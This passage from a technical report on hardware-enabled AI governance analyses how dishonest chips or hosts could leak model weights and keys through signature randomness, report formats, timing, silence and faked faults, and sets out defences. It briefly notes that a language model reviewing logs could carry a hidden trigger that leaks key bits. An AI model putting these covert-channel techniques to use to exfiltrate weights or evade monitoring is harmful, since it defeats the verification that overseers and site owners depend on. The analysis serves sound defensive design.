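Editing a signed report normally invalidates its signature, but Ateniese and colleagues showed that a firewall can replace the signature itself if it is "re-randomisable". Anyone can turn a valid signature of this type into another, chosen at random from all the valid signatures on the same message. The firewall checks each signature, replaces it with a random valid one, and forwards the report. The verifier can still confirm that the report is genuine, but the chip's original signature never leaves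 the site.

If a signature is invalid, the firewall has to permanently stop forwarding that device's messages. Otherwise, the chip could leak secret bits by sending a valid signature for a 1 and an invalid one for a 0. Ateniese and colleagues prove that no firewall for signatures can work without this ability to shut down.

That rule is harsh for a chip that must report every minute, because a single hardware error could silence it permanently and make the host look guilty. The rule also lets a dishonest chip leak about 19 bits by choosing which of the year's 525,600 heartbeats to spoil. That leak is well below the 128-bit limit for a key, and the chip can do it only once.

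The table compares these methods for one heartbeat, assuming that the chip does send a valid signature.

| Method | Most the signature can hide | What the host needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ECDSA | 256 bits | – |
| Deterministic ECDSA or EdDSA | 256 bits | The chip's secret data, which the host can't have |
| RSA with fixed padding, or BLS | 0 bits | An honestly generated key and a check of every signature |
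| ECDSA with a jointly chosen random number | 0 bits | Chip support for the protocol and a limit on restarts |
| Re-randomisable signature with a reverse firewall | 0 bits | A less common signature scheme and a rule for shutting down |

For new chips, unique signatures are probably the best choice because they need no interaction between the chip and the host. Joint random numbers suit existing chips that can sign only with ECDSA, if a firmware update can add the protocol. Ordinary ECDSA signatures are not fully re-randomisable, so the firewall of Ateniese and colleagues would not work with them.

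### Keys that nobody chose alone

All these methods depend on how the device gets its keys. Sandia's engineers faced this problem with seismic sensors for monitoring a nuclear test ban. If one country had generated a sensor's signing key, it could later have disowned an embarrassing reading by claiming that a defector had forged it. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the sensor therefore had to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it.

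Even then, the side that built the sensor might have hidden something inside it. Under several proposals, one side would build a batch of devices and the other would choose some to dismantle.

An AI chip that generates its own key could pick a private key that its designer can predict, which would open the broad channel if the chip uses ordinary ECDSA. It could also try many key pairs until the public key contained a few chosen bits, then leak them by publishing that key. A key installed at the factory can't leak the host's secrets this way, but the designer may have kept a copy.

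*True2F* also includes a protocol for generating keys jointly, similar to joint signing. The token contributes a secret share and the browser adds randomness, so the token cannot choose the final key and the browser does not learn it.

Some devices need many keys. For example, an Nvidia GPU's attestation key may change with a firmware update because it depends on the start-up measurements. *True2F* derives a separate key pair for each website from one master pair, and the browser can check that the token derived each one correctly. A similar method might let the host check a GPU's new public key without learning the private one.

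RSA needs particular care because the proof for unique signatures assumes an honestly generated key, and a badly formed RSA key may allow several signatures for some messages and none for others. A host that checked every signature would probably notice the missing ones quickly, but it would be safer for the device to prove that its key is well formed before it sends any reports.

### Encrypted reports

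If the chip encrypts its reports so that only the verifier can read them, the host can't check their contents. All 1,600 bits of a 200-byte heartbeat might then be stolen data, and at that rate the weights would leak in 35 days, as in the earlier case.

Giving the host the decryption key lets it read the contents, but encryption usually adds random data. A common method sends an initialisation vector, a random value that makes identical messages look different once encrypted. Bellare and colleagues show that dishonest code can replace this value with an encrypted copy of the user's key that only the attacker can read, so a single message can leak the whole key.

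If the device restarts, it might send the same value again and reveal the leak. The paper therefore describes a second version that needs no memory. Each message leaks one randomly chosen bit of the key, along with its position. The attacker would need about 620 messages to collect every bit of a 128-bit key, which would take a little over ten hours at one heartbeat per minute.

Encryption can likewise be designed to leave the device no choice of output. In a scheme with unique ciphertexts, each message has only one encrypted form that the recipient will accept at that point in the conversation. The device must keep track of its position, for example with a counter, instead of picking random values. Bellare and colleagues prove that malicious code then can't leak anything through the encrypted messages, provided the messages always decrypt correctly. They also explain how to convert widely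 used encryption methods, such as GCM, into this form.

The proof does not cover timing or the exchange that sets up a connection. When two computers agree on a key, they usually send each other random values, which could also carry stolen data.

It is simpler to keep encryption off the chip. The chip signs a readable report, the host checks it, and a gateway that the host trusts encrypts it before sending it to the verifier. The verifier loses little because the host already knows the reported facts, and the signature still prevents the host from altering them.

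### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A large quantum computer could break RSA, BLS and ECDSA, but the standard replacement, ML-DSA (also known as Dilithium), makes hidden messages a much bigger problem. Its signatures are 2,420, 3,309 or 4,627 bytes long depending on the security level, according to *Performance Analysis of Quantum-Secure Digital Signature Algorithms in Blockchain* (2026), and most of that space depends on random numbers that the signer picks.

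ML-DSA uses a method called "Fiat–Shamir with aborts", outlined in *High-Throughput GPU Implementation of Dilithium Post-Quantum Digital Signature* (2022). The signer commits to some random numbers, called a mask, and hashes the commitment with the message to obtain a challenge. It then multiplies the challenge by the private key and adds the mask to get its response. Some responses would reveal information about the private key, so the signer discards them and starts again with a new mask.

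In the smallest version, the mask contains 1,024 numbers of 18 bits each. A receiver with the private key can subtract the key's contribution and recover the whole mask, which can hide up to about 18,400 bits. If the example site's heartbeats used this scheme, the full weights could leak in three days, or in four and a half hours with 16-fold compression.

Even a receiver without the private key can read much of the mask. The key changes each number in the response only slightly, so the mask's leading digits remain visible. A dishonest signer could hide roughly 10,000 bits per signature without revealing the private key by spacing the mask's values widely enough. With ECDSA, a sender whose receiver lacks the key could hide only a few bits, through repeated attempts.

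ML-DSA has a deterministic version, but the host can't check that the chip uses it, for the same reason as with ECDSA. Choosing the mask jointly would be harder than jointly choosing ECDSA's random number, because even an honest signer often has to discard its first attempt. A dishonest signer could start again just to get a different mask and claim that it had to.

Signatures built from hash functions look more promising. The signer reveals secret values whose hashes match its public key, and finding a different set of acceptable values would require breaking the hash function. Standard versions also add a random value to each signature. Since that value is public, the chip and the host could choose it together using a simple coin-flipping protocol.

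The switch may not be urgent for heartbeats. A future quantum computer could decrypt recorded messages, but it couldn't forge a heartbeat that the verifier had already received and dated. A scheme could therefore use RSA or BLS for now, as long as the chips can move to a hash-based method before quantum computers make forgery practical.

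## Fixing the format and shrinking the answer

Once each message has only one valid signature, a dishonest device can hide data only in the signed fields. The host can't edit those fields after the device signs them, so the host and the verifier need to agree on the format beforehand.

### A remedy for each kind of field

Constant fields are the easiest to deal with. The device can leave out the message type and version number, and both sides can add them back before they check the signature.

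The layout has to be fixed too. In JSON, a common text format for data, named fields can come in any order. A report with 50 fields has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, so a device could hide 214 bits in the order alone, even if every value was true. Optional spaces and leading zeros would make room for more. A format that gives each field a set place and length leaves only one way to write each message.

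If the host can work out a field's correct value, it should do so before forwarding the report. The host can sometimes make this possible by logging a little more. For example, a language model's output can vary slightly with the number of requests a chip processes together. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the same hardware and software can reproduce an output exactly if the host also logs this number, one integer for each pass through the model, so checking the output gives a pass or fail.

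Rounding works well on measurements that the host can check only approximately. A power reading in whole watts could hide 4.4 bits if the host's own meter was accurate to within 10 watts. If the device rounds to the nearest 100 watts, the host will usually accept only one value. It will accept two when the true figure is within 10 watts of a rounding boundary. If readings are evenly spread, this happens about 20% of the time, so each reading could hide an average of 0.2 bits.

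Rounding helps much less against a program that changes the real power draw. The program could still hold the chip near any of eight levels, from 0 to 700 watts, and send 3 bits per reading. Reporting one daily average instead of 1,440 readings would cut this to 3 bits a day per chip, or 3.5 bits per second across the example site. A bound such as "below 1,000 watts" couldn't carry a hidden message if the chip could never draw that much, but the verifier would learn almost nothing from it.

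The host could also fill in the reading from its own meter and have the device sign only if the device's sensor agrees to within 10 watts. This is a form of Lampson's masking that a verifier could accept, because the host can shift the figure only slightly. The device could then use the reading to leak data only by refusing to sign.

Free fields need values that the device doesn't choose. A counter can replace a precise timestamp, and zeros can fill the padding. Cankaya and colleagues warn that some network fields have to stay unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess them may be able to hijack a connection. For these, they use random numbers that the two parties draw together, prepare in bulk and use strictly in order, so that a device can't skip ahead to a number that suits it. Their gateway doesn't rewrite fields inside the message itself, such as fan speed and GPU temperature,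 so the parties need rules to limit those.

### Redesigning one heartbeat

The table applies these remedies to an illustrative 200-byte heartbeat.

| Field | Original form | Most it could hide | New form | Most it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version and message type | 4 bytes | 0 bits | Left out | 0 bits |
| Device identifier | 16 bytes, set at the factory | 0 bits | Unchanged | 0 bits |
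| Firmware hash | 32 bytes | 0 bits | Unchanged, and the host compares it with the approved file | 0 bits |
| Time | 8 bytes, in nanoseconds | 20.9 bits | 4-byte count of minutes | 0 bits |
| Nonce | 32 bytes, chosen by the device | 256 bits | Drawn jointly by host and device | 0 bits |
| Power and temperature | 3 bytes | 6.7 bits | Left out | 0 bits |
| Status | 41 bytes of text | 328 bits | 1 byte, "OK" or "fault" | 1 bit |
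| Signature | 64 bytes, ECDSA | 256 bits | 48 bytes, BLS | 0 bits |
| **Total** | **200 bytes** | **868 bits** | **133 bytes** | **1 bit** |

The original heartbeat could leak 1.4 million bits per second across the example site, enough to send the full weights in 64 days. The new form could still leak 1,667 bits per second, twice the limit for the weights, because dishonest devices could switch between "OK" and "fault" every minute.

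The host can fix this by requiring a device that reports a fault to keep reporting it until the host and verifier have investigated. If the investigation lasts at least until the end of the day, the device can choose only whether and when to report a fault. That gives it 1,441 options a day, or 10.5 bits, well below the limit of 128 bits for one accelerator. The whole site could then leak about 12 bits per second.

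A key that all the accelerators share would still be at risk. Every dishonest chip would hold the key, so each could compute on its own whether to raise a false fault and in which minute. The site sends 144 million heartbeats a day, and five false faults among them could carry 128 bits. The host therefore still has to keep shared keys away from the components that write reports.

### Checking the rules on site

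A device on site could apply the agreed rule and send the verifier only the result, rather than the measurements. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls such a device a guarantee processor. It would sit beside the accelerator or on the same chip, inside a tamper-evident enclosure. It could monitor the accelerator's memory, network traffic or power draw, and would be simple enough for outsiders to audit.

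If the accelerator had followed the rule, the guarantee processor would sign a certificate. The owner could inspect the certificate before anything left the site, then show it to the verifier or keep it. If the verifier was expecting a certificate, it would still learn something from not receiving one. Both sides would also need a way to certify the guarantee processor.

Petrie and Aarne explain how these devices could count the operations in a training run. Each guarantee processor keeps a list of the accelerators whose work could have influenced its data, with a count for each. When one accelerator sends data to another, it sends the list too. The receiver adds any new entries and keeps the higher count where the two lists differ.

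A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends the data back. The first accelerator would add the returned total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two had performed only 3,000.

The guarantee processors can add up the separate counts and compare the sum with a limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), from the same series, gives the example of a certificate that a model took fewer than a set number of operations, without revealing the exact figure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes similar certificates for other properties, such as the results of a model's safety tests.

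However, Petrie and Aarne suggest that exported data could carry a certificate with the detailed list, so that someone could later combine several results without counting any work twice. Each entry would include a 128-bit session number that the guarantee processor generates itself. On the example site, 100,000 of these numbers could hide up to 12.8 million bits, enough for 50,000 keys. The list should stay on site if the aim is to release only one bit.

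### Red and green lights

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. A state may want to prove that a container holds plutonium from a weapon, but any useful radiation measurement would reveal classified information. MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* describes a system that keeps the detectors and their data behind an "information barrier". A computer behind the barrier compares each measurement with an unclassified threshold, and a green or red light outside shows whether the object matches the declaration.

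*Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (Whiteson and MacArthur, 1999) lists six properties to check, including the plutonium's mass, age and mix of isotopes (forms of the element with different atomic weights). With one light for each property, an inspection could reveal at most six bits. Whiteson and MacArthur advise designers to have as few connections through the barrier as possible and to prevent the display from controlling the detectors. They would rather remove a possible leak than rely on people to follow procedures, and MacArthur adds that the best way to protect data is never to collect it.

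The inspectors also need evidence that the lights are accurate, so MacArthur gives the system two modes. In open mode, it measures unclassified material and the inspectors can see all the data. In closed mode, it measures the secret object and they see only the lights. An AI scheme could do the same by testing a guarantee processor on a model whose weights are already public.

Britain and Norway jointly designed an information barrier, and each built a prototype. Hoibraten (2011) describes an exercise in which radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the partners later tested the system on real plutonium, at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and with standard samples in 2014. The barrier checks only whether the ratio of two isotopes exceeds an agreed threshold. The UK government's *Presentation on the UK-Norway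 Initiative on nuclear warhead dismantlement verification* explains that a host would usually declare a lower bound instead of a precise number.

### What a series of answers can reveal

One yes-or-no answer can carry one bit, so *n* answers can carry *n* bits, even if each comes with a cryptographic proof. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it, but *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points out that the verifier still learns whatever the claim itself reveals.

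A verifier who can choose each question after seeing the last answer can find a number by repeatedly halving the range it could be in, as with Smith's "Is it at least this?" questions. If a training run used no more than 10²⁶ operations, 20 such questions would reveal its size to within about 10²⁰ operations. If the guarantee processor can read a 256-bit key, 256 questions, one for each bit, would reveal the whole key.

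Whoever updates the checking rules can use them to ask accelerators new questions. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, suggests that authorities might need to update the rules about every ten minutes to respond to an AI emergency. If every accelerator gave one new one-bit answer after each update, each could leak 144 bits a day, which is more than its limit, and a 256-bit key in about 43 hours.

Dalrymple's proposal doesn't depend on sending such answers. Its rules mainly control which computations the hardware may run, and the hardware must protect the owner's secrets whatever later updates it receives. This protection would be hard to guarantee if the device could both read the weights and send out signed answers.

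A dangerous question may also be hard to spot. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running on site could review an accelerator's logs for attempts to disguise forbidden work. Its verdict might be only one bit, but a hidden trigger could make that bit depend on part of a key, and reviewers can't read a model's billions of weights for such a trigger as they would read ordinary code.

### Limiting the questions and the updates

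The simplest protection is a short, published list of questions with fixed thresholds and a maximum number of answers. Any change to a threshold should count as a new question. A weekly one-bit answer for the whole site would total 104 bits in two years, below the 128-bit limit for a shared key, while a daily answer would total 730 bits.

The host can reduce this further because it knows what it ran and can often predict the correct answer. Suppose it stops the reports at the first unexpected "no" and calls for an investigation. That "no" can come on any of the 730 days or not at all, so the daily answers have only 731 possible outcomes and can leak at most 9.5 bits.

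For updates, Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor accept new rules only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed them. They suggest that replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while a smaller one could change a setting within an agreed range. This makes sense for enforcement but is risky for secrecy, because anyone who can repeatedly move a threshold within its range can search for a training run's size. The scheme should also limit how often such settings can change.

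A vote may not protect the host either. If three of five signatures are enough, the other four parties can approve a question that the host opposes. One solution is to require the host's signature for any update that changes what leaves the site, but not for updates that restrict what the host may run. If those also needed its signature, the host could veto the rules it is supposed to follow.

Dalrymple also wants updates to be able to rule out certain future policies permanently. The parties could use this to ban any question about the contents of the weights. But if permanent code has a security flaw, nobody may be able to fix it without the users' cooperation, as Petrie and Aarne note about a fallback version of the rules.

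If the device only issues certificates, the host doesn't have to install every update immediately. Each certificate can identify the rules the device applied, so the verifier can decide whether they are recent enough. The host then has time to review new rules before they run near its secrets.

### Logs that stay on site

Some violations will emerge only later, so the verifier may want records it can check then. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping detailed logs on site and releasing them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's black box. They estimate that describing each accelerator's work might take 10 kilobytes per second. That comes to 1 gigabyte per second for the example site, or about 86 terabytes a day.

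The site can send the verifier a 32-byte hash of each day's log instead. The hash commits the host to that log. In the scheme by Cankaya and colleagues, the verifier receives only hashes, and an optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything sent. The verifier can later pick random records to check at a secure facility. If the host had falsified 0.1% of the records, checking 3,200 would have a 96% chance of revealing it.

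Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the log, but the verifier can guess what the log contains and hash each guess to see which one matches. If an entry can only be "training", "inference" or "idle", three attempts are enough. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip performing 200 trillion hashes per second could test 5.2 × 10²⁰ possible model answers in a month. That covers every three-token sequence from a vocabulary of 200,000, and about a third of four-token sequences. If only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, it covers every six-token sequence and about half of seven-token sequences. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many messages together.

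For shorter entries, the host needs a salt, a random string added to the entry before hashing. With a 128-bit salt, the same chip would need about 2⁵⁹ months to try every possibility, even for a one-word entry. Each entry needs its own salt, because the host has to reveal the salt when the verifier checks that entry, and revealing a shared salt would expose all the other entries to guessing.

But a dishonest device that picks the salt can control some of the hash's bits by trying salts until those bits match the data it is leaking, as with the narrow channel in signatures. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) describes the general method, called rejection sampling. Bitcoin miners do something similar, varying their input until the hash has enough zeros. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) puts the requirement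 at about 76 zero bits, which takes about 2⁷⁶ attempts and a huge number of machines. A device that tried a million salts per second could control about 36 bits of a daily hash.

The host and the device should draw the salt jointly, so that the device can't choose it. The host should keep the salt secret from the verifier, who could otherwise go back to guessing.

The device might still influence the hash by varying the log's wording. If ten entries can each read either "error" or "fault", the device can try 1,024 versions of the log, enough to set about ten bits of the hash. It could also change the order of simultaneous events or the last digits of their times. The log therefore needs fixed codes, coarse times and a set order, as the heartbeat does. The host should also recompute each hash before releasing it.

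### What the verifier gives up

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a trade-off between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. For example, a verifier who receives only a "no" can't tell whether the host broke the rule by a wide margin, missed a threshold by 1%, or has a faulty sensor. Norway and the United Kingdom found their system's pass or fail results hard to interpret when the object's true composition was unknown, even though they had measured the system's performance on known samples.

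False alarms are a bigger problem on a large site. If a daily check wrongly failed an honest accelerator once in 1,000 days, the example site would have about 100 false alarms a day. A single yes-or-no answer to whether every accelerator had passed would almost always be "no". A better question might be whether fewer than 200 had failed, though a cheating host could then hide some real failures below that limit.

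Repeating a failed check is the obvious way to find an error, but each repeat produces another answer that could leak information. Whiteson and MacArthur therefore want the design to include, from the start, procedures for correcting errors without revealing secrets. The host's technicians can still read the full diagnostics on site. Sending the verifier one of four fixed fault codes would add only two bits per fault and might distinguish a broken sensor from an opened enclosure.

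A host that fails a check unfairly may not want to reveal its real work to prove its innocence. Petrie and Aarne suggest it could instead build a small, harmless program that triggers the same false alarm. This would show that the check can be wrong, but not that the original work was allowed.

A dishonest host could also keep adjusting forbidden work until it passed the check, and the verifier, without raw measurements, would not notice the attempts. To counter this, Petrie and Aarne propose improving the check over time and rerunning it on old logs. Each rerun could leak more about old secrets, so the host should reserve part of its leakage budget for them. Ten reruns a year, with one answer each for the whole site, would raise the two-year total from 104 bits to 124, just under the limit for a shared key.

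## Controlling timing, rate and silence

A dishonest chip can control almost nothing in a heartbeat in the new format, but it can still control when or whether it sends one. With 100 distinguishable send times per heartbeat, timing alone would leak 11,000 bits per second from the example site, which is 14 times the limit for the weights.

The host's four main controls are a fixed message size and schedule, re-timing, dummy messages, and a cap on total output. Each leaves some leakage that another has to limit.

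### A fixed size and schedule

Many monitoring systems send a message only when something happens, such as an error. Encryption doesn't hide the message's timing or length from an eavesdropper, so a governance report should go out at set times, whether or not anything has happened, and should always be the same length. The redesigned heartbeat is 133 bytes whether it reports "OK" or "fault".

Fixing the message size closes the length channel. A schedule stops the chip from signaling with extra messages, but it only slows the timing channel. If the chip could send its heartbeat at any point in the minute, in steps of 10 milliseconds, it would have 6,000 choices and could leak about 12.6 bits per heartbeat. A one-second window would leave 100 choices, or about 6.6 bits. The chip runs its own clock, so a stricter rule would be hard to enforce from outside.

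### Re-timing

To close the timing channel, the host needs a separate device between the chips and the outside link, with a clock that the chips can't influence. An inspecting gateway can do this job. It works in three steps:

1. Each accelerator delivers its heartbeat at any time during one minute.
2. The device stores the heartbeats and sends nothing yet.
3. During the next minute, it sends them at even intervals, one every 0.6 milliseconds, in order of device number.

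A heartbeat's departure time no longer depends on when the chip sent it. This reduces the timing leak from 11,000 bits per second to zero, provided every heartbeat arrives before its deadline. It also delays heartbeats by up to two minutes.

The fixed order matters as much as the even intervals. If the device forwarded heartbeats in the order they arrived, an intruder who controlled that order could choose among 100,000! (factorial) arrangements. That choice could encode about 1.5 million bits a minute, or 25,000 bits per second, more than twice the original leak.

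Cankaya and colleagues found a similar problem in their gateway. If it collects traffic for 10 milliseconds at a time on a link of 100 gigabits per second, up to 625,000 small packets fit into each window. The number of packets could therefore carry about 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits per second, and the order of packets from different connections could carry far more. They propose fixing both the order of the connections and the number of packets each one sends per window. A sender could then signal only by opening and closing connections, so a reporting site should keep one connection always open.

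A dishonest Fleet Intelligence agent could also encode two bits in each export by retrying it between zero and three times. With 12,500 agents reporting every minute, that would come to 417 bits per second. The re-timing device can prevent this by accepting all the attempts and forwarding one copy.

The deadline has to be late enough for even the slowest messages. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defence for AI services that answer faster when they have recently processed a similar prompt, which lets an attacker learn about other people's prompts by timing the replies. The defence holds back the start of each answer until a set moment and delays the rest by the same amount. That moment had to match the 97th percentile of the slow answers, because methods with less overhead left differences in the slowest cases that an attacker could still use. If even 3% of heartbeats arrived late, there would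 be 3,000 gaps a minute. But a chip needs only a fraction of a second to sign a heartbeat and has a minute to deliver it, so heartbeats should rarely be late unless someone delays them deliberately.

### Dummy messages

If a heartbeat doesn't arrive, the re-timing device can send a dummy of the same size in its place. On an encrypted link, an eavesdropper can't tell the dummy from a real heartbeat. The verifier, and anyone who steals its records, can still see that the heartbeat is missing, because the device has no key to sign for the chip.

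Research on AI chat services shows that partly disguising traffic achieves little. These services usually send an answer in small encrypted pieces as the model writes it, so an eavesdropper can see each piece's size and timing. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this reveals a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one up to 100 times to 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations using packet sizes and timing.

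They scored the classifiers by a measure that combines how many target conversations a classifier finds with how many of its alarms are correct. A perfect score is 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 98% on 17 of the 28 models. McDonald and Bar Or then tried three defences, with these results for GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
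| Adding text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injecting fake packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect, and grouping tokens worked much better for most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried. They think random padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, but nobody in their experiment was trying to send a message. A dishonest chip could repeat its signal or use an error-correcting code, so random padding should work less well against it.

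In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated dummy packets by copying real ones into random places in the traffic. When they added 20% more packets, their classifier still identified the topic at least 77% of the time in five of six tests, but only 30% of the time in the other. Accuracy dropped below 40% in all six only when the dummies doubled the traffic.

Even when every packet is the same size, the timing and pattern of messages can leak information. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task. After removing all information about size, they could still identify the task from the timing and pattern of the exchanges 54% or 59% of the time, depending on how the agents were organised, compared with 10% by guessing.

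Sending traffic at a constant rate hides much more, but the overhead is high for ordinary internet use. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites overheads of 135% in bandwidth and 78% in delay for Tamaraw, a constant-rate defence for the anonymity network Tor. Lighter defences add less overhead, but recent attacks can still be more than 90% accurate against them.

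Governance reports are a much easier case because they are already small and regular. All the example site's heartbeats together need only 1.8 million bits per second, so even doubling that would use very little extra bandwidth. A host therefore has no good reason to use random padding instead of sending at a constant rate.

### A cap on total output

A hardware cap limits how many bits can leave the site per second, for example by using a link that physically can't run any faster. The cap slows every leak through message content without stopping any. It doesn't limit timing channels, because the timing of the bits can carry information beyond the bits themselves.

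The advantage of a cap is that it still works if the other controls fail. Suppose dishonest chips filled every bit of every heartbeat with stolen data. The table shows how long the weights would take to leak through a cap just high enough for the redesigned heartbeats.

| Reporting interval | Cap for the whole site | Full weights | Compressed 160-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 1.8 million bits/s | 52 days | 8 hours |
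| One day | 1,230 bits/s | 206 years | 15 months |
| Two days | 616 bits/s | 412 years | 2.6 years |

With one report every two days, the cap alone would satisfy the 790-bit limit. The host could then protect the weights without finding any covert channels, provided the link carried nothing else and nobody could signal through timing. The cap would not protect keys, because one 133-byte message can hold four of them.

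A cap also needs some slack so the site can catch up after a network failure. A common design lets the link save unused capacity up to a set maximum. That maximum should be small, because an attacker could also save capacity and then leak a key or source file in one burst.

### Reporting less often

Longer intervals between reports also reduce leakage through timing and silence. The next table gives rates for the whole example site, in bits per second. The rates in the last column are for the case where a device that misses a report must stay silent until an investigation ends, at the end of the day or later.

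| Reporting interval | Timing, without re-timing | Silence, if devices can skip any report | Silence, if devices must then stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 11,000 | 1,667 | 12 |
| One hour | 185 | 28 | 5 |
| One day | 7.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If each report must still leave within a particular second, moving from one report a minute to one a day cuts the timing leak 1,440-fold, even without re-timing. A chip that could send its daily report at any time of day would have 8.6 million possible sending times, and the site would leak 27 bits per second.

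At 6.6 bits a day, one accelerator would need 39 days to leak a 256-bit key. If 39 accelerators shared the key, they could leak it in one day.

### Acknowledgements and the NRL Pump

The site also receives messages, such as challenges from the verifier and rule updates. The sender needs to know that each message has arrived, so the site acknowledges it, and the timing of that acknowledgement can leak secrets.

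Military computers had this problem when a less secret system, "Low", sent data to a more secret one, "High". *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993), from the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), proposed a device to go between them. Without it, a malicious program in High could acknowledge one message quickly to send a 0 and the next slowly to send a 1. By using many different delays, it could leak nearly one bit in the time the fastest possible acknowledgement takes. If that time were 10 milliseconds, it could leak almost 100 bits per second.

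The Pump works as follows:

1. Low sends a message to the Pump, which stores it in a buffer.
2. The Pump acknowledges the message itself, without waiting for High.
3. The Pump passes the message to High and waits for High's acknowledgement.
4. The Pump keeps a moving average of High's recent acknowledgement times, and delays its own acknowledgements to Low by random amounts so that they take about as long on average.

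The last step keeps the buffer from filling up. If Low sent messages faster than High accepted them, the buffer would eventually fill. The Pump could then accept a new message only when High took an old one, and Low could detect High's timing again. Matching the average barely affects performance in normal use, because Low can't outpace High for long anyway.

High can still influence the average, but only slowly. For example, it can answer quickly many times to lower the average, pause to let the buffer fill, and then send one signal. If the Pump averages the last *m* acknowledgements, this takes at least 2*m* + 1 times the shortest acknowledgement time. Kang and Moskowitz conclude that a buffer for *n* messages cuts the worst-case capacity to 1/*n* of its original value, as long as *m* is at least *n*. With room for 100 messages, the leak in the example would fall from 100 bits per second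 to 1.

The random delays must not have a known maximum that High can exceed. If they never went above 50 milliseconds, High could wait longer, and Low would know the extra delay was deliberate.

The 1/*n* figure is partly a judgement, because Kang and Moskowitz did not fully analyse an attacker who signals only by shifting the average, though they thought the limit would still hold. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* describes the Pump as a standard way to reduce such channels. If a verifier sends only a few challenges a day, acknowledging them at fixed times would be simpler. The Pump is more useful for heavy traffic that can't wait for a schedule.

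### Predictive mitigation

A fixed schedule works badly if messages sometimes take much longer than expected. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, proposed a device that predicts when messages will be ready and adjusts when it is wrong. They showed that it can keep total leakage to a level that grows only with the square of the logarithm of time.

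In a simple version, the device starts by predicting one message a minute and holds any early message until its predicted time. As long as every message is ready on time, the output follows the prediction and an observer learns nothing from the timing. If a message is late, the observer learns that the prediction failed. The device then doubles the interval, so the sender has fewer chances to cause another failure.

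Two years contain about 2²⁰, or a million, one-minute slots. A dishonest chip can choose any of them for its first miss, which conveys about 20 bits. The interval is now two minutes, so at most half a million slots remain and the next miss conveys at most 19 bits. The total is roughly:

20 + 19 + 18 + … + 1 = 210 bits

For *T* slots, this is about half the square of log₂ *T*. Doubling the period to four years adds only 21 bits, whereas it would add another million bits for a chip that could skip any heartbeat without consequences. At 210 bits per accelerator in two years, the whole example site could leak an average of 0.33 bits per second.

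However, accidental faults also slow the schedule. After ten misses, an accelerator would report only once every 17 hours. The host and verifier could reset the interval after an inspection, but each reset would also create new opportunities for deliberate leaks.

Wei, Harris and colleagues later found that predictive mitigation gives insufficient and uneven protection to general-purpose programs, whose running time can depend on the secret they are processing. They proposed a measure called "tail victim" for the share of secrets with the worst leakage. Heartbeats should be easier to protect because signing one takes about the same time whatever else the chip is doing.

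### Missed heartbeats and faked faults

Causing a missed heartbeat doesn't require access to the signing key. An ordinary program might crash the accelerator or keep the machine too busy to report, and the host couldn't easily prove that the failure was deliberate.

Real hardware fails often enough to provide cover. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 hours of GPU time. Cankaya and colleagues use this rate to predict about 96 failures a day at a site with 200,000 GPUs. In their scenario, the site's operator is the suspected sender, and it cuts off AI answers and blames the hardware. If an answer can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point where it stops can carry 13 bits:

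96 failures × 13 bits ≈ 1,250 bits a day

They round this to 1 kilobit a day. That figure excludes the choice of which answers to cut off, which could more than double the total.

At the same failure rate, the example site would have 48 failures a day. If all of them were fake and each caused one missed heartbeat, the senders could choose which 48 of the day's 144 million heartbeats to miss. That choice could carry about 1,100 bits, which is a negligible fraction of the weights but enough for four keys. If each failed device could also choose among 64 error codes, each failure would carry six more bits, or 288 a day for the site.

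Cankaya and colleagues suggest screening the records for suspicious failure rates. This would catch a sender that caused thousands of failures, but not one that stayed close to the normal rate. If the remaining leak is too large, they suggest that the gateway add "pseudo-failures" that outsiders can't distinguish from real ones.

Pseudo-failures suit chat answers better than heartbeats. If a share *d* of all heartbeats goes missing at random, each faked miss can carry at most log₂(1/*d*) bits. Holding back 1% of heartbeats would cut the capacity of each faked miss from about 23 bits to 6.6, and the daily total from 1,100 bits to about 320. But the verifier would see 1.44 million missing heartbeats a day and couldn't tell which ones indicated tampering.

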